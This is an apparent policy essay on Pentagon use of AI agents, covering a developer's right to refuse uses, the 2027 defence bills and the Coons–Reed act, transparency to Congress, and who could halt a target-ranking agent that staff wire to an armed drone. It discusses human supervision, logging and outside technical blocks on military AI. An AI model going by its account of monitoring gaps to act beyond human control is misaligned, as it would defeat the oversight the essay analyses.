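The case for letting a developer refuse is strongest when the objection is about reliability. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it should know more than most customers about how the model fails. A manufacturer that considers its product unfit for a dangerous job shouldn't have to sell it for that job, and a refusal before the sale gives the customer time to look elsewhere. By May, eight other companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

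A company that objects on grounds of reliability, though, should specify what test result would change its mind, and drop the objection once models achieve it. Anthropic's objection to surveillance is different, because much of it would still apply if Claude never made a mistake. The company has no special authority to decide how far the state may watch its citizens. It was probably right that the law has fallen behind, but legislators should be the ones to update it.

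Suppliers should be free to refuse to sell a model for a certain use, but they should not be able to interfere with one already in service, except by warning the government of a fault. The government should be free to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon could always do. If it goes further and punishes a supplier for refusing, other suppliers may keep quiet about what their models can't do, and commanders would then lose a warning they need.

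The hardest case would be a critical job that only one company's model could do. The government might then have reason to compel the company to supply the model, which would settle who decides but wouldn't make the model more reliable.

### What Congress has proposed

A new statute would change every "any lawful use" contract at once, because it would change what is lawful. The most detailed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which the committee finished on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it endorses the Pentagon's wish to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy but would attach conditions:

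- **Human judgment.** Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in, end its operation and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- **Testing.** The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
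- **Incidents.** The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Nuclear weapons.** AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate one.

These conditions are more specific than the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the draft would also put into law, but they don't specify how much time or information a person needs before approving a strike. The testing requirement may be hard to meet, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential fighting skills. That assessment could provide some of the missing evidence on whether people who rely on agents can still work without them.

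The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* was introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capabilities" before prototyping and again before fielding, consulting the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the second check. Under the current directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons at each stage. The bill would therefore give most of the power to one official, who is also responsible for the board that removes barriers to adopting AI.

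Each verification would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, an agent could run on many different models before its verification expires, so whether a new model counts as a similar variant would matter more than the expiry date. The bill requires monitoring for changes in data, surroundings and use, which would help if someone acted on the results.

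Coons and Reed would also prohibit monitoring or profiling people in the United States without a warrant, except for activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". That exception could allow the kind of surveillance that worried Amodei, which is lawful because no law anticipated it.

### Agents that support decisions

An agent that ranks targets but doesn't fire weapons might fall outside most of these proposals. The Coons–Reed bill puts each AI capability at one of two levels, with the higher level for those whose failure would "severely affect" the mission. A target-ranking agent would surely qualify for the higher level. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which could remove the same agent from the review. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", so both readings are plausible.

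Both readings cause problems. If the exemption applies, nobody has to review an agent that may determine what a missile hits. If it doesn't, an under secretary may have to verify every agent that a sergeant builds, even one for travel claims. The senators could fix this by removing agents that find, rank or recommend targets from the exemption and keeping it for everything else.

| Measure | Latest stage reported | Effect on a target-ranking agent |
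|---|---|---|
| Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act | In force | None, unless it is part of a weapon that gets a waiver |
| Senate committee's 2027 defence bill | The committee finished its draft on 10 June | Possibly testing, incident reports and records of how it chose targets, if the final text covers it |
| Coons–Reed bill | The senators introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate draft adopted much of it | Review by an under secretary or none at all, depending on how officials read the exemption |
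| House committee's 2027 defence bill | The committee approved it on 5 June | New guidelines, with the details largely up to the Pentagon |

The House draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, but it covers this agent most clearly because its scope includes systems that only make recommendations. A combined bill could take its scope from the House draft and its requirements from the Senate draft.

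According to NOTUS, the Senate's version had not yet reached the floor in the summer, and Liang thought it uncertain whether its provisions on autonomous weapons and AI would become law. Congress often finishes the annual defence bill in December, so anyone drafting rules now should check the final text before relying on either version. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Requirements to keep records and report incidents should last longer, because they don't depend on how a particular model works.

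Congress may also limit how the Pentagon treats suppliers. One of next year's defence bills would stop the government from designating an American company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms, according to a courtroom spectator's account, *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What Congress and the public can see

Lawmakers can enforce a limit only if they find out that someone has broken it. Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon often hides even basic information about military AI from Congress and the public, including which systems it is adopting, how well they work and whether their use complies with the law of war. The military's inventories of AI projects are secret. Toh and Ayoub also doubt that the Pentagon itself always has the data it needs to check suppliers' proprietary systems. The Air Force made a similar complaint to congressional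 auditors.

The Pentagon's general position, the official told NOTUS, is that the military complies with all American laws and keeps a person in the loop for critical decisions. The official wasn't responding to the Brennan Center, and the assurance doesn't address the center's complaint about evidence.

Keeping detailed test results from the public is justified, because an enemy who knew which reports an agent tends to miss could exploit the weakness. But that risk is a poor reason to withhold the results from the congressional defence committees, which already handle classified material.

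The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* already requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of Directive 3000.09 to Congress within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that can have a classified annex. An agent that the directive doesn't cover needs no waiver, so Congress would not hear about it this way.

Congress now has a harder time getting information from suppliers. On 20 November, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must also withhold from Congress any communications that officials decide are protected by executive privilege. A committee that wanted a supplier's account of why an agent failed might therefore have to argue with the White House first.

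### How quickly each could stop a breach

Suppose a wartime headquarters is short of staff, and someone gives its target-ranking agent a tool that lets it send its first choice to an armed drone without waiting for an officer. The agent has probably become part of an autonomous weapon system that nobody has reviewed.

| | Who could see the breach | What they could do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
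| Commanders | Officers on duty and anyone who reads the logs | Pause the agent or cancel its access | Minutes, once someone notices |
| Supplier | Probably nobody at the company | Complain, or refuse further business | Weeks or months |
| Congress | Committee members, if the Pentagon or a witness tells them | Hold hearings, cut funding or change the law | Months or years |

The commander could stop the agent fastest, but may have approved the change and is also busy fighting a war. The supplier can't see the agent's work and, under NSPM-11, shouldn't be able to switch it off. Congress would receive a notice within 30 days only if the Pentagon noticed that the agent had become part of a weapon, recognised that it needed a waiver, and issued one.

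The courts are slow too. The appeals court in Washington took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even though it expedited the case and both sides knew what had happened.

The best protection would be a technical block that prevents the headquarters from connecting a targeting agent to a weapon without a key held by someone outside the unit. The agent's log should also go automatically to an office that doesn't report to the commander, such as the operational testing office or an inspector general. American law already protects service members who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and units should tell everyone who works with agents how to make such a report. Congress could write the block and the outside log into the defence bill. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board then couldn't waive them, because it can waive only requirements that aren't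 in statute.
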